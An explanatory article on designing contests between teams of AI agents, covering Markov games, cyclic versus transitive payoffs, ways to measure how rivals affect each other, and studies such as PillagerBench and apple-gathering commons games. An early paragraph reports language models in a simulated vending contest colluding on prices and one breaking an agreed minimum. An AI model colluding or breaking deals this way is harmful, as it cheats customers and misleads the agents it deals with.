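# Competition and cooperation between teams of AI agents: designing shared resources and contested objects

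## How teams can compete without affecting each other

An AI agent is a computer program that observes part of a world, chooses actions and works towards a goal over many steps. A team is a group of agents that share a goal or a score. Researchers pit teams against each other in grid-world games, Minecraft and simulated markets, sometimes to rank them and sometimes to see how they behave towards rivals. Ranking them is easy, because researchers can just compare each team's points. It is harder to design a world that gives either team a reason to pay attention to the other. A contest can look competitive even when neither team has such a reason.

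AI models can be ranked against each other without affecting each other's results. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs a benchmark in which a language model manages a simulated vending business. In the version described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model works alone through a simulated year, and its score is the money it holds at the end, averaged over five runs. No model can undercut another's prices or take its customers. In another test, Andon Labs put three models in charge of competing machines and let them email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

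### Agents, games and rewards

The standard model of several agents in one world is the Markov game. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define a two-player version. The game has a set of states, and each player has a set of actions. At every step both players act at once, and the current state and their joint action fix the probabilities of the next state. Each player also receives a reward, a number that depends on the same state and the same joint action. A player may see only part of the state. Its policy is the rule that turns what it sees into a choice of action, or into probabilities over actions. Its payoff is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

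V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1.

In a Markov game, a rival's actions can affect both the next state and a player's reward, but the definition doesn't require them to affect either. For example, two players digging in separate, sealed caves are still playing a Markov game.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by playing many times and shifting towards the actions that brought more reward. Self-play means training an agent or team against copies or earlier versions of itself. A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools, code or messages over many steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, counts a system as an agent only if it can pursue a high-level objective such as "make money" and change its surroundings directly, which in practice takes write access to a computer. The policy of a language-model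 agent is the model together with its instructions and tools. Someone designing a contest for these agents may be unable to retrain them for it, and can then adjust only the setting and the stated goal.

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a rival's given policy. When every player's policy is a best response to the others', the players are at a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing policy alone. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to language-model agents. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two shops both profit from high prices, but each would like to charge a little less than the other.

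The labels "competitive" and "cooperative" describe only the agents' rewards. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, a catalogue of research games, classifies a task as competitive if one agent's gain is another's loss, and as cooperative if all agents receive the same reward. It lists the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles between two armies, as fully cooperative because the learning agents all fight on one side and the game's built-in AI commands the enemy. Similarly, the label "competitive" doesn't indicate whether the agents ever meet.

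### A score difference needs no contact

Suppose two teams dig for ore in separate caves. Team A's score is its own points minus team B's, the rule that Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PillagerBench*, use for team contests in Minecraft. Write a for A's plan, b for B's plan, and P for the points a plan brings in:

A's score = P(a) − P(b)

Suppose teams A and B mine ore, and each team's score is the amount it digs up minus the amount its rival digs up. A controls only how much it digs up itself. If B digs up 40 pieces instead of 4, A's score drops by 36 whichever plan A chooses, so A's best plan stays the same. A could therefore prepare without knowing who its rival is, even though the game is zero-sum.

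Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive when each agent has a rating and the result of any match is the difference between the two ratings. In such a game, the choice of opponent doesn't affect the solution. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, show this more generally. They split any finite game into three components, one of which they call nonstrategic. *Decomposition of games* (2019) describes a purely nonstrategic game as one in which each player's payoff depends only on the other players' strategies. Adding such a component to a game doesn't change its equilibria, because an equilibrium depends only on what a player would gain by switching strategies. B's total is a nonstrategic term in A's score. Subtracting it makes the contest zero-sum without changing either team's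 incentives.

The argument assumes that teams maximise their expected margin. A team that cares only about winning may benefit from gambling when it is behind.

An opponent can affect how fast an agent learns even when the agent's best plan is the same against everyone. Balduzzi and colleagues consider games of this kind in which an S-shaped curve converts the difference in ratings into a probability of winning, as in the Elo system for chess. An agent that trains against a much weaker opponent wins almost every time whatever it does, so small improvements bring hardly any extra reward and learning stalls. A well-matched opponent can therefore speed up training. If a team turns out stronger after training against better opponents, that alone is no evidence that the teams affected each other within the game.

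### Farm, raid and guard

In this next example, which uses invented numbers, the teams can change each other's scores. Each team picks one plan for the whole match and wants the largest margin over its rival. Farming earns 10 points. Raiding earns 7, including anything the raiders keep, and takes 5 away from the rival.

If B farms, A's margin is 0 from farming and 2 from raiding, because raiding leaves A with 7 and B with 10 − 5 = 5. If B raids, A's margin is −2 from farming and 0 from raiding. Raiding therefore improves A's margin by 2 whatever B does.

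A loses half its harvest when B raids. This is outcome dependence, in which one team's conduct changes the other team's result. "Result" here means a team's own total before the rival's is subtracted, since otherwise any ranking of teams would count as outcome dependence. Strategic dependence means that one team's conduct also changes what the other team should do. The farm-and-raid game has none, because a raid is worth 12 points of margin (7 earned, 5 denied) and farming is worth 10 against any opponent. The game is still transitive, despite the fighting. The fighting is also wasteful, because two raiding teams finish with 2 points each and two farming teams with 10 each, while the margin is zero in both cases.

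Social psychologists drew much the same distinction decades ago. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) uses their terms. A player has "fate control" to the extent that its choice changes the other's outcome, and "behaviour control" to the extent that changing its choice can lead the other to change theirs. The paper's experiment included a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known mixed-motive game. Competing raised a player's own outcome by 20 whatever the other player did, and lowered the other's by 40. Mutual cooperation gave each side 60 and mutual competition gave each 40. Fate control was therefore 40, and behaviour control was zero. These values apply to a single round, which is what the participants played. Over many rounds, cooperating can be the better choice against a rival that copies the player's last move, because each choice then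 affects what the rival does next.

Changing the numbers in the farm-and-raid game would not make a team's best plan depend on its rival's. Suppose both teams in a contest have the same two plans, and each team wants the largest margin. If one plan beats the other by x, switching to it improves a team's margin by x whichever plan the rival uses, from 0 to x against the weaker plan and from −x to 0 against the stronger one. The stronger plan is therefore best in both cases, however violent it is. Strategic dependence in a symmetric, one-shot contest of this kind requires at least three plans.

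So add a third. Guarding earns 8 points and stops raids, in the sense that the raiders still collect their 7 but take nothing from the guarded team. A's margins are now:

| A's plan | B farms | B raids | B guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Raid | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Guard | −2 | +1 | 0 |

Raiding beats farming by 2, guarding beats raiding by 1, and farming beats guarding by 2. Each plan is the best response to one of the others, so A needs to know or guess what B will do. In the only equilibrium, both teams choose at random, farming with probability 1/5, raiding with probability 2/5 and guarding with probability 2/5. Against a rival who mixes this way, every plan averages zero. Farming, for instance, loses 2 with probability 2/5 and gains 2 with probability 2/5.

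Adding a third plan does not guarantee a cycle. If guarding earned 6 instead of 8, it would lose to raiding by 1, and raiding would beat both other plans. For the cycle to exist, guarding must earn more than raiding, farming must earn more than guarding, and a raid's earnings plus the damage it does must exceed what farming earns. The values here meet these conditions, since 7 < 8 < 10 < 12.

Raising the damage of a raid from 5 to 8 changes the equilibrium to 1/8 farming, 1/4 raiding and 5/8 guarding, which is more guarding and less raiding than before. A designer who made raids stronger in the hope of seeing more attacks would therefore see fewer, at least from teams that play the equilibrium.

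Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which each plan's wins and losses cancel out. The cyclic part makes the choice of plan depend on the rival. In the example, averaging each row of the table gives raiding a rating of 1/3, farming 0 and guarding −1/3. Subtracting the rating differences from the table leaves rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 5/3 points. With only farming and raiding, the same calculation leaves zero.

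Plain self-play can fail to produce better teams when teams affect each other. Suppose training always produces a best response to the latest team. Starting from a farming team, it produces raiders, then guards, then farmers again. Each new team beats the one before it, but after three rounds nothing has improved. As Balduzzi and colleagues note, this kind of self-play relies on the assumption that a team that beats its latest predecessor also beats the earlier ones, which is false when the game has a cycle. A drawback of letting teams affect each other is therefore that calling one team "the best" may be meaningless unless its opponents are specified.

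### Direct and indirect interaction

Teams interact directly when one acts on the other, for example by raiding it, blocking a doorway, offering a trade or sending a false message. They interact indirectly when one acts on something both use, for example by emptying a well before the rival arrives. The two often occur together. In the Gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, players pick apples from a common supply and can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player, though they get no reward for the hit itself.

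Rival teams are engaged when they act on each other, or on something both need, in ways that create outcome dependence or strategic dependence. Trade counts as engagement just as combat does. Two teams that share a map but never alter each other's prospects are not engaged, even if they often meet.

One reason to let teams affect each other is that it tests teamwork under opposition. A division of labour that works without opponents may fail when a rival can attack whichever teammate is alone. Schipper and colleagues recommend contests between teams as a test of collaboration partly because the agents must adapt to an opponent while they coordinate. Another reason is that a rival who keeps improving poses new problems, and the skills agents develop in response may be useful elsewhere. Hao and colleagues describe SPIRAL, a system in which two language-model agents play zero-sum language games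 against each other over many turns, and report that the agents acquired general problem-solving tactics along with skill at the games. A more practical reason is that a conflict can be studied in a simulation, where it does less harm than in a real business. Agents already work in shared codebases and markets, where they will soon encounter each other more often, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

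### Resources, objects and prizes

A designer who wants teams to affect each other can change the resources they use, the objects they must obtain, and the prize they compete for.

A shared resource is a supply that both teams draw on, so what one team takes is unavailable to the other, at least for a time. It lets the teams affect each other indirectly even if they cannot attack each other. Teams have little reason to notice each other when the supply is larger than both can use, such as a lake with more fish than they can catch.

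A contested object is a thing or place that both teams need and that one team can hold, move or deny to the other, such as a key, a bridge or the only furnace. It gives the teams a place to meet and can also put pressure on their teamwork. In Level-Based Foraging, one of the games in the *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* catalogue, agents can collect an item only if their combined levels reach the item's level, so a high-level item needs several agents beside it at once. If such an item is between two teams, a team that wants it has to leave something else unattended.

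The prize is the rule that turns what happens into reward, and it can undo the other two choices. In the earlier example of farming, raiding and guarding, we can keep the map and weapons the same but reward each team for its own points instead of the margin. Farming then beats raiding by at least 3 points whatever the rival does, so a team that understands the game never raids. Neither team needs guards, so both farm.

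The prize can also determine whether sharing a resource affects which plan a team should choose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both teams may farm a single field. A team that farms it alone earns 10, two teams that farm it together earn 8 each, and a team that fishes elsewhere earns 9 whatever its rival does. If each team counts only its own points, it should fish when the rival farms and farm when the rival fishes, so the field creates strategic dependence without any contact between the teams. If each team maximises its margin over the other, it should farm in both cases, because joining the rival in the field instead of fishing lowers its own score by 1 point and the rival's by 2.

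## Measuring how much rival teams affect each other

In the examples so far, the payoffs were given. The designer of a Minecraft arena or a trading game knows the rules, but usually has to run matches to find out what each plan earns against each rival. Four tests are useful: replacing the rival with a team that does nothing, swapping one active rival for another, playing every team against every other, and counting what the teams do to each other.

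The tests should use each team's own points, before the designer subtracts, shares or rescales them. Both sharing and subtracting points can make teams seem to affect each other when they don't. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gives an example of sharing in which two agents solve separate copies of a maze and each receive the average of their two results.

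### Replacing the rival with one that does nothing

Write P(a, b) for the points that team A earns on average when it follows plan a and team B follows plan b, and P(a, 0) for what A earns when B stands still. B's effect on A is then

P(a, 0) − P(a, b)

A positive number means that B's activity lowers A's score, and a negative number means that it helps A. If the number stays close to zero in both directions, whatever the two teams do, there is no outcome dependence, and no strategic dependence either, because each team's total depends only on its own plan. The test needs just one extra opponent, so it makes sense to run it first.

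The designer should try several plans for B. In the single-field example, a team earns 10 points if it farms alone and 8 if it shares the field, so B lowers A's score by 2 points if B farms and doesn't change it if B goes fishing. A designer who tested only against a fishing rival would wrongly conclude that the teams don't affect each other. Effects can also cancel out, for instance if raiders destroy five points' worth of crops and drop five points' worth of loot on the way home.

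A large effect shows that A's earnings depend on whether it has an active rival, but they may not depend on which rival it has. For example, if every active rival takes half the harvest, A earns much less than it would against an idle team, but it has no reason to prepare differently for different opponents.

### Swapping one active rival for another

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define two measures of what changes when the same agent is in the same environment with a different set of co-players. "Action dependency" is the difference in the agent's sequence of actions, and "reward dependency" is the difference in its reward, each averaged over many pairs of co-player sets. The difference between two rewards x and y can be calculated as 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't, or as |x − y| / (|x| + |y|).

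Either dependency can occur without the other. If a team turns to look whenever a rival passes but loses no time by it, the rival has affected the team's actions but not its points. Rivals can also affect a team's points without changing its actions, as when a team walks the same route every match and some rivals strip the fields ahead of it.

Action dependency is also different from strategic dependence, which concerns what a team should do. *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which 18 language models played a strategy game of the same name entirely through text. GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games. When all the tournament's games were grouped by how they unfolded, 93 of Astra's fell into one group, an early attack led by a unit called the marauder. Astra hardly varied its play with its opponent. But the game has three types of infantry that counter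 one another in a cycle, and three of Astra's four losses were to Claude Fable 5.1, which answered the same opening with the unit that beats marauders. A different opening might have done better against Fable. If so, Astra's best plan depended on its rival, even though its actual plan hardly did.

To test directly for strategic dependence, the designer has to hold the rival fixed, try each of team A's plans, note which does best, and repeat with another rival. With agents that learn, this means training a new team against each rival and then swapping the rivals.

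*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2017, contains an early exchange of this kind. The researchers trained several pairs of agents in identical conditions apart from the random seed, and then made agents from different pairs play together. They measured the proportion of reward lost:

loss = (average with the original partner − average with a new partner) / average with the original partner

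The loss was 34%, 63% and 72% on three maps of laser tag, a game where a player earns a point for tagging the other. It was 0.3% in an apple-gathering game without tagging and 2% in a pathfinding game. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) attributes the two low figures to the agents having independent policies that need no coordination.

The low figures are weaker evidence of independence than they look. The researchers added the two players' rewards together, so an apple that one player took from the other made no difference to the total. In the pathfinding game, both agents earned a point when both had reached their destinations, so a partner that stood still would have reduced both scores to zero. Swapping partners lowered scores so little because every trained partner had learned to walk to its destination. Exchanging competent, similar agents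 can therefore hide a dependence that an idle opponent would reveal, so it's worth including rivals that differ in both skill and style.

A team's win rate can vary with its opponent's skill even when the two teams don't affect each other. If they dug in separate caves, the team would still win less often against faster diggers. Artiles and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in their tournament, a handbook of advice that a stronger model had written after reading Haiku's games. With it, Haiku won 55% of its games against Claude Sonnet 5 and none against Claude Opus 5. Mammadli (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, likewise found that the performance of ten language models varied with the opponent across five games. Swapping a team's opponent is evidence that the teams affect each other only if the swap changes the team's own points or which plan is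 best for it.

When the contestants are teams, a test should also change only the opponent. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) describes a game of tag in which two chasers try to catch a runner. The researchers replaced one chaser in one test and the runner in another, and conventionally trained chasers did much worse in both. If a designer assembles a new line-up from old agents and the score drops, the cause may be that the teammates weren't trained together.

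Chen and colleagues condense the results of many swaps into a single number, the Level of Influence. It is the mutual information between an agent's reward R and its co-player's policy θ, given the agent's own policy φ:

I(R; θ | φ) = the average, over φ and θ, of KL( P(R | θ, φ) ‖ P(R | φ) )

KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In effect, the formula measures how much knowing which co-player the agent faced improves predictions of its reward. If the co-player does not affect the agent's reward, the value is zero.

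Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, calculated how much players influence each other in four two-player games, on four maps each. The effect of map size varied between games. In a game of pure coordination, the influence value fell from 1.12 on the smallest map to 0.98 on the largest, but in Chicken, where both players lose out if neither gives way, it rose from 1.29 on the smallest map to 1.44 on a large open one. Within each game, training with varied co-players generally helped more on maps with more influence, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99, though each correlation rests on only four maps.

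The measure's values aren't comparable between games, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the scale of the rewards differs. Estimates of mutual information from a few matches per pairing also tend to be above zero when the true value is zero, so it would be wise to calculate the measure for a version of the game in which the players can't reach each other as well. Finally, the measure covers only outcome dependence, so it would be high even in the farm-and-raid game.

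### Playing every team against every other

With more than a few teams, the natural next step is a table with one row and one column for each. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) treats each agent as if it were a single strategy in a simpler "empirical game", and estimates the payoffs from many matches. Each entry is an average over N simulated matches, as *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) sets out:

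P(a, b) ≈ (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

The table's entries may be win rates or scores. *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (2020) calls a table an "evaluation matrix" if it records the scores of both the winner and the loser. Recording both scores is better for measuring dependence, because a team can win more often when its own score rises or when its rival's falls, and win rates don't distinguish these cases.

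Outcome dependence appears as variation along a row of A's own points. To find strategic dependence, take two of A's plans, a and a′, and calculate the advantage of one over the other against each rival, using whatever A is trying to maximise (U):

U(a, b) − U(a′, b)

In the farm, raid and guard example, the advantage of raiding over farming is 2 against a farming team, 2 against a raiding team and −3 against a guarding team. The sign changes, so which is better depends on the rival's plan. If the advantage had only shrunk from 2 to 1, the rival's plan would have affected how much the choice mattered, but raiding would still have been better. Subtracting the payoff of farming from that of raiding also removes the nonstrategic component that Candogan and colleagues describe.

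Tables like these need many matches. In *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026), a fighting game for teams of five, each pair of entrants plays 200 games, 40 on each of five maps that no entrant trained on. Every two games share a random seed, and the teams swap ends between them so that neither benefits from where it starts. The nine entrants played 7,200 games in total, which took about eight minutes on one graphics card.

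Language models are slower and more expensive to run. Artiles and colleagues also swapped starting positions, but they played only ten games per pairing and used a Swiss tournament, which matches models with similar records. Only 90 of the 153 possible pairs among their 18 models met. That is enough to rank the models, but a designer who wants to know which model's plan works against which opponent has no results for the other 63 pairs.

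Both tournaments also summarise the results as ratings, which can't represent a cycle in which team A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest checking for such cycles by taking the teams three at a time and counting how often their results put them in a consistent order.

A table shows a team's weakness only if another team in it can exploit that weakness. Hawili and colleagues cite a case from Google Research Football, a simulated football game, in which an agent learned to beat a frozen earlier agent but played poorly against the game's built-in opponent. A useful table therefore includes teams developed in different ways and some held-out opponents.

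### Counting contacts and hostile acts

Scores alone don't show how one team affected another, so designers also log events such as attacks, trades, blocked paths and stolen items. In games with a tagging beam, researchers count how often players fire it, and some also calculate measures of peace and equality. MARL-BattleGrounds can record 11,192 metrics per game, and 81% of them specify who did what to whom.

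It matters how much each team affects the other, as well as the total, because a count of fights can make it look as if both teams were fighting when one hardly took part. For example, when Hawili and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, control a team, that team used its agents' basic abilities 31 times per game, while its opponents used theirs 271 times. The model's team made 5 kills across 90 games, and its agents died 10.8 times per game.

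Teams can fight more without the fighting deciding who wins. Among the nine tournament entrants, kill rate had almost no correlation with a team's rating (0.02), while death rate had a strong negative correlation (−0.83). Hawili and colleagues treat these correlations as exploratory because they tested 138 metrics and only one trend survived the correction for testing so many.

Teams can interact without affecting each other. In one Minecraft cooking match that Schipper and colleagues describe, an agent on the red team destroyed all the potato and sugar cane crops, but the blue team had already harvested the potatoes it needed and won by 18 points. A log would record thorough sabotage, although it seems to have done the blue team little or no harm.

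Teams can also affect each other without contact. In the same game, one built-in opponent digs up potatoes and replants the plots with sweet berries. A rival that planned to bake potatoes then has to cook something else, even if the two never meet. A log of only meetings and attacks would not include this, so it should also record what each team does to things the other needs.

Deterrence is harder to log. If both teams in the farm, raid and guard game choose to guard, no raid happens, but each team gives up 2 points of farming income because raids are possible. One way to detect this is to remove the hostile action from the game and run the matches again. If the teams then go back to farming, the threat of raids had been affecting their choices.

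### PillagerBench: separate areas and common farms

PillagerBench combines an idle opponent, a swap test and a table of matches in two Minecraft contests. Two teams of two agents play for two minutes, and each team tries to beat the other by the largest margin it can.

In Mushroom War, each team has its own area with mushroom blocks and slime blocks. Harvesting a mushroom block yields zero to two mushrooms, worth a point each, and a team scores only for mushrooms from its own area. Slime always grows back after a while, but mushrooms grow back only when at most seven of the area's twelve slime blocks remain. One agent therefore needs to keep clearing slime while the other harvests. A team can still invade its rival's area to break mushrooms or add slime.

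In Dash & Dine, both teams share eight small farms, some chickens and a cow. They turn the ingredients into food and hand it in for points. Dishes that are more filling, such as pumpkin pie, earn more points. Each team may hand in only three kinds of food, so an early choice can turn out badly if the rival team uses up or destroys an ingredient that food needs.

Schipper and colleagues calculate four results for a team, here called red, against an opponent called blue:

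- Points: P = red's average score.
- Points denied: S = σ − blue's average score, where σ is the average that blue scores against a team that does nothing.
- Margin: D = the average of red's score minus blue's score.
- Win rate: W = (wins + half the draws) / number of games.

It follows that D = P + S − σ. σ is fixed for a given set of opponents, so any change in the margin is the change in red's own points plus the change in the points it denies them.

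The paper calls S "sabotage", but a team can deny points without meaning to. Picking the last carrots for its own soup lowers the rival's score just as trampling them would. A baseline team that performed random actions denied its opponents 0.67 points per game. S can also be negative, meaning the opponents scored more than they would have against an idle team. One possible cause is that mushrooms drop to the ground when an invader breaks them, and the owners can pick them up.

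#### Familiar and unfamiliar opponents

The main system Schipper and colleagues tested is TactiCrafter, which runs on a language model. Before each match it writes a short plan for the team, using notes on how the game works and a guess at the opponent's tactics. Each agent then writes code to carry out its part. The system keeps its notes between matches, so it can learn from experience without retraining. It can also read the opponents' chat, where agents automatically announce many of their actions.

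To find out whether it adapted to particular opponents, the researchers let TactiCrafter play five matches against one built-in opponent and saved its state. From that state it played a sixth match against the same opponent and, separately, against each of the others. (Scores in Dash & Dine are divided by ten throughout, to make them similar in size to those in Mushroom War.)

| Contest and sixth opponent | Points | Points denied | Margin | Win rate |
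|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War, same | 15.53 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mushroom War, different | 13.95 | −0.71 | −3.65 | 0.33 |
| Dash & Dine, same | 11.12 | 5.91 | 2.73 | 0.60 |
| Dash & Dine, different | 10.32 | 1.94 | −2.04 | 0.44 |

Schipper and colleagues conclude that the opponent's strategy has little impact on a team's own objectives in Mushroom War but is much more important in Dash & Dine. The win rates and the points denied to opponents are both consistent with this. Changing the opponent made no difference to the win rate in Mushroom War but lowered it by 0.16 in Dash & Dine. The formula for the margin implies that the opponents would have averaged 16.89 points against an idle team in Mushroom War and 14.30 in Dash & Dine. TactiCrafter therefore denied a familiar opponent 10% of that score in Mushroom War and 41% in Dash & Dine.

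The other columns fit less well. With an unfamiliar opponent, the margin fell by 3.98 in Mushroom War, not much less than the 4.77 in Dash & Dine. TactiCrafter's own points fell by 1.58 in Mushroom War and by only 0.80 in Dash & Dine. If opponents had little effect on a team's own harvest in Mushroom War, we would expect the smaller drop there. The win rate could stay the same while the margin fell because it doesn't measure the size of a win or loss.

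The samples are also small. If the researchers used all five built-in opponents, including the idle one, and repeated everything three times as they describe, each "same" row is based on about 15 matches. The difference between win rates of 0.60 and 0.44 is then two or three matches, and the paper gives no error bars for these figures.

#### Training against a copy

A self-play experiment showed a larger contrast between the two games. TactiCrafter played 20 consecutive matches against a copy of itself, and the researchers tested it against the built-in opponents along the way. Its margin against those opponents improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 matches in Mushroom War, but worsened from 3 to −5.2 after 20 in Dash & Dine. Schipper and colleagues explain that in Dash & Dine the system learned to counter its own tactics, and what it learned failed against opponents that used other tactics.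 In Mushroom War it mostly became more efficient at harvesting.

This is plausible, but the contests differ in more than what the teams share. Dash & Dine has recipes with several steps, furnaces, replanting and a choice among many foods, so agents have more ways to learn something wrong that would hurt their team against any opponent. In one of the self-play matches, an agent looked for sweet berries in its inventory instead of on the farms and concluded that there were none. Both teams had also adopted a system of signals that made them wait unnecessarily.

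The map in Dash & Dine also gives the blue team an advantage when two identical teams meet, because the sweet berry bushes are closer to blue. The researchers evaluated TactiCrafter as the red team. If they had swapped sides, as MARL-BattleGrounds and TextCraft did, they could have separated the effect of the opponent from the effect of the starting position.

The matches between built-in opponents give better evidence for strategic dependence in Dash & Dine. The team that harvests sweet berries has the best overall win rate, so if any plan is best against every rival, it must be this one. But it loses to a team that replaces berry bushes with potatoes, and a second potato team should do better against that team, because two identical teams ought to come out about even. This means no single plan is best against every rival, unless the uneven map caused the berry team's defeat.

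The results support a weaker conclusion than the paper's. Rivals probably affect each other more in Dash & Dine, particularly by denying each other points, but they also affect each other in Mushroom War.

#### Denying the most and winning the least

Schipper and colleagues also ran TactiCrafter with three different language models. The version with o3-mini denied its opponents the most points, 2.44 per game, but had the lowest win rate, 0.36. The version with GPT-4o denied 1.55 points per game, but it earned more points itself (13.05 against 7.91) and had a higher win rate, 0.46. Ranking the versions by points denied would therefore put the one with the lowest win rate first.

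o3-mini scored nearly 40% fewer points than GPT-4o, which the paper attributes to its concentrating on sabotage at the expense of its own score. It was also slow, taking 25 seconds per reply while the game continued. But agents write their first code before the match begins, and o3-mini needed an average of only 0.37 further rounds per match. By the paper's formula, it was therefore idle for about nine seconds of the two-minute match, which is probably too little to explain the gap.

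The third model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all three have long been superseded. TextCraft's tournament in November 2026 included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and there is no reason to expect these models to repeat o3-mini's mistake or get worse through self-play in the same way. The PillagerBench win rates are best read as a record of what older models did. The dependencies built into the rules, such as the common farms and the three-food limit, are the same for any model.

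A cleaner experiment would change only whether the teams share farms. One could give each team in Dash & Dine a private copy of the farms, keep the recipes, distances and time limit the same, and repeat the swap test and the self-play. If performance still declined after self-play, the game's complexity would be the likelier cause. If it no longer declined, that would be good evidence that sharing the farms had made the opponent's tactics matter.

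## Setting the supply and layout of a shared resource

A designer who gives rival teams a shared resource, such as the common farms in Dash & Dine, has to decide how much to supply, how it grows back, where to place it and whether one team can keep the other away from it. Each choice changes what a team gains by obstructing its rival.

### Supply and demand

Demand is the amount that all the agents together would collect if the resource never ran out. In a hypothetical example, twelve agents can each pick one apple every five steps, so demand is 2.4 apples per step. If at least that many grow, an agent gains nothing by driving off a rival, because it was already picking as fast as it could. If only 1.2 grow per step, each apple a rival picks leaves one fewer for the other agents.

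Leibo and colleagues varied the supply in Gathering, their apple-picking game for two players. An apple is worth one point and reappears a fixed time after a player picks it. Players can also fire a beam at each other, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a fixed time. The researchers changed both intervals, trained agents for 40 million steps, and measured how often they fired while both were in play. Agents fired more when apples were slow to return and when time-outs were long. A long time-out gives the shooter more time alone with the apples. When apples came back faster than one agent could pick them, agents didn't learn to attack, even when they gave a lot of weight to future rewards.

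The agents' ability to learn also affected how often they fired. Agents with larger neural networks fired more, probably because aiming at a moving rival is hard to learn, while picking apples requires little attention to the other player. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience fired less, because the extra experience helped them dodge more than it helped them aim. So if agents in a new arena leave each other alone, the supply may be too large, or the agents may not have learned how to attack.

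Leibo and colleagues also made peaceful and aggressive agents play each other. Most of the settings in which individual and joint interests conflicted were prisoner's dilemmas, in which aggression was the better policy against either kind of rival, even though two peaceful players did better than two aggressive ones. Fighting back against an aggressive rival works better than staying peaceful because the two players take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples. Scarcity therefore created strong outcome dependence. But if we treat the game as a single choice between these two policies, there was no strategic dependence, just as in the farm-and-raid game.

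### Resources that grow back

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a larger game with twelve agents, each learning independently and keeping its own apples. In this "commons game", an apple is more likely to grow back if there are other apples within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing nearby changes |
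|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Picking one apple from a full patch does almost no harm, but picking the last one leaves the patch bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably, since it would have suffered the whole loss from overharvesting. When twelve agents play, each gets the full benefit of the apples it picks but suffers only part of the loss. Agents can also fire a beam that removes anyone it hits for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty.

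Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents got better at finding apples and stopped using the tagging beam, which brought them no benefit, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map by about the middle of each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to tag competitors when apples were scarce and take the apples those competitors would have picked. They later tagged each other when apples were more plentiful too. Because some agents were always out of the game, the apples had time to grow back, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

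Perolat and colleagues repeated the training without the beam, and the agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode. This is good evidence that the time-outs helped preserve the supply. It is weaker evidence that the agents trained with the beam learned restraint, since time-outs leave fewer agents picking, which would slow the depletion even if each one picked as fast as before.

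When apples regrow, restraint becomes a strategic choice because a rival can take the apples that a team leaves to grow. If two teams share the regrowth equally and each wants to win by the largest margin, restraint later adds the same amount to both harvests and leaves the margin unchanged, but the team that held back has still given up the apples it left. A designer who wants to see whether rivals can preserve a resource should therefore score each team on its own harvest.

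#### Four measures of how a group is doing

Perolat and colleagues describe the group's behaviour with four measures. For N agents playing T steps, where Rᵢ is the number of apples agent i collects, these are:

- Efficiency = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T, the group's harvest per step.
- Equality = 1 − (the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2N × the total harvest). It is 1 if everyone collects the same amount and 1/N if one agent collects everything.
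- Sustainability = the average time at which agents collect their apples. A harvest spread evenly over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and one spread evenly over the first half gives about 250.
- Peace = (NT − the total steps agents spend in time-out) / T, the average number of agents in play. With twelve agents who each spend a quarter of the game in time-out, it is 9.

In a real run, each measure is averaged over episodes, and the measures are most informative together. Efficiency was about the same at the end of training as at the beginning, so a designer who looked only at that measure might have concluded that the agents' behaviour had hardly changed. Peace fell steadily during the recovery, so a low peace value doesn't always mean that a group is doing badly.

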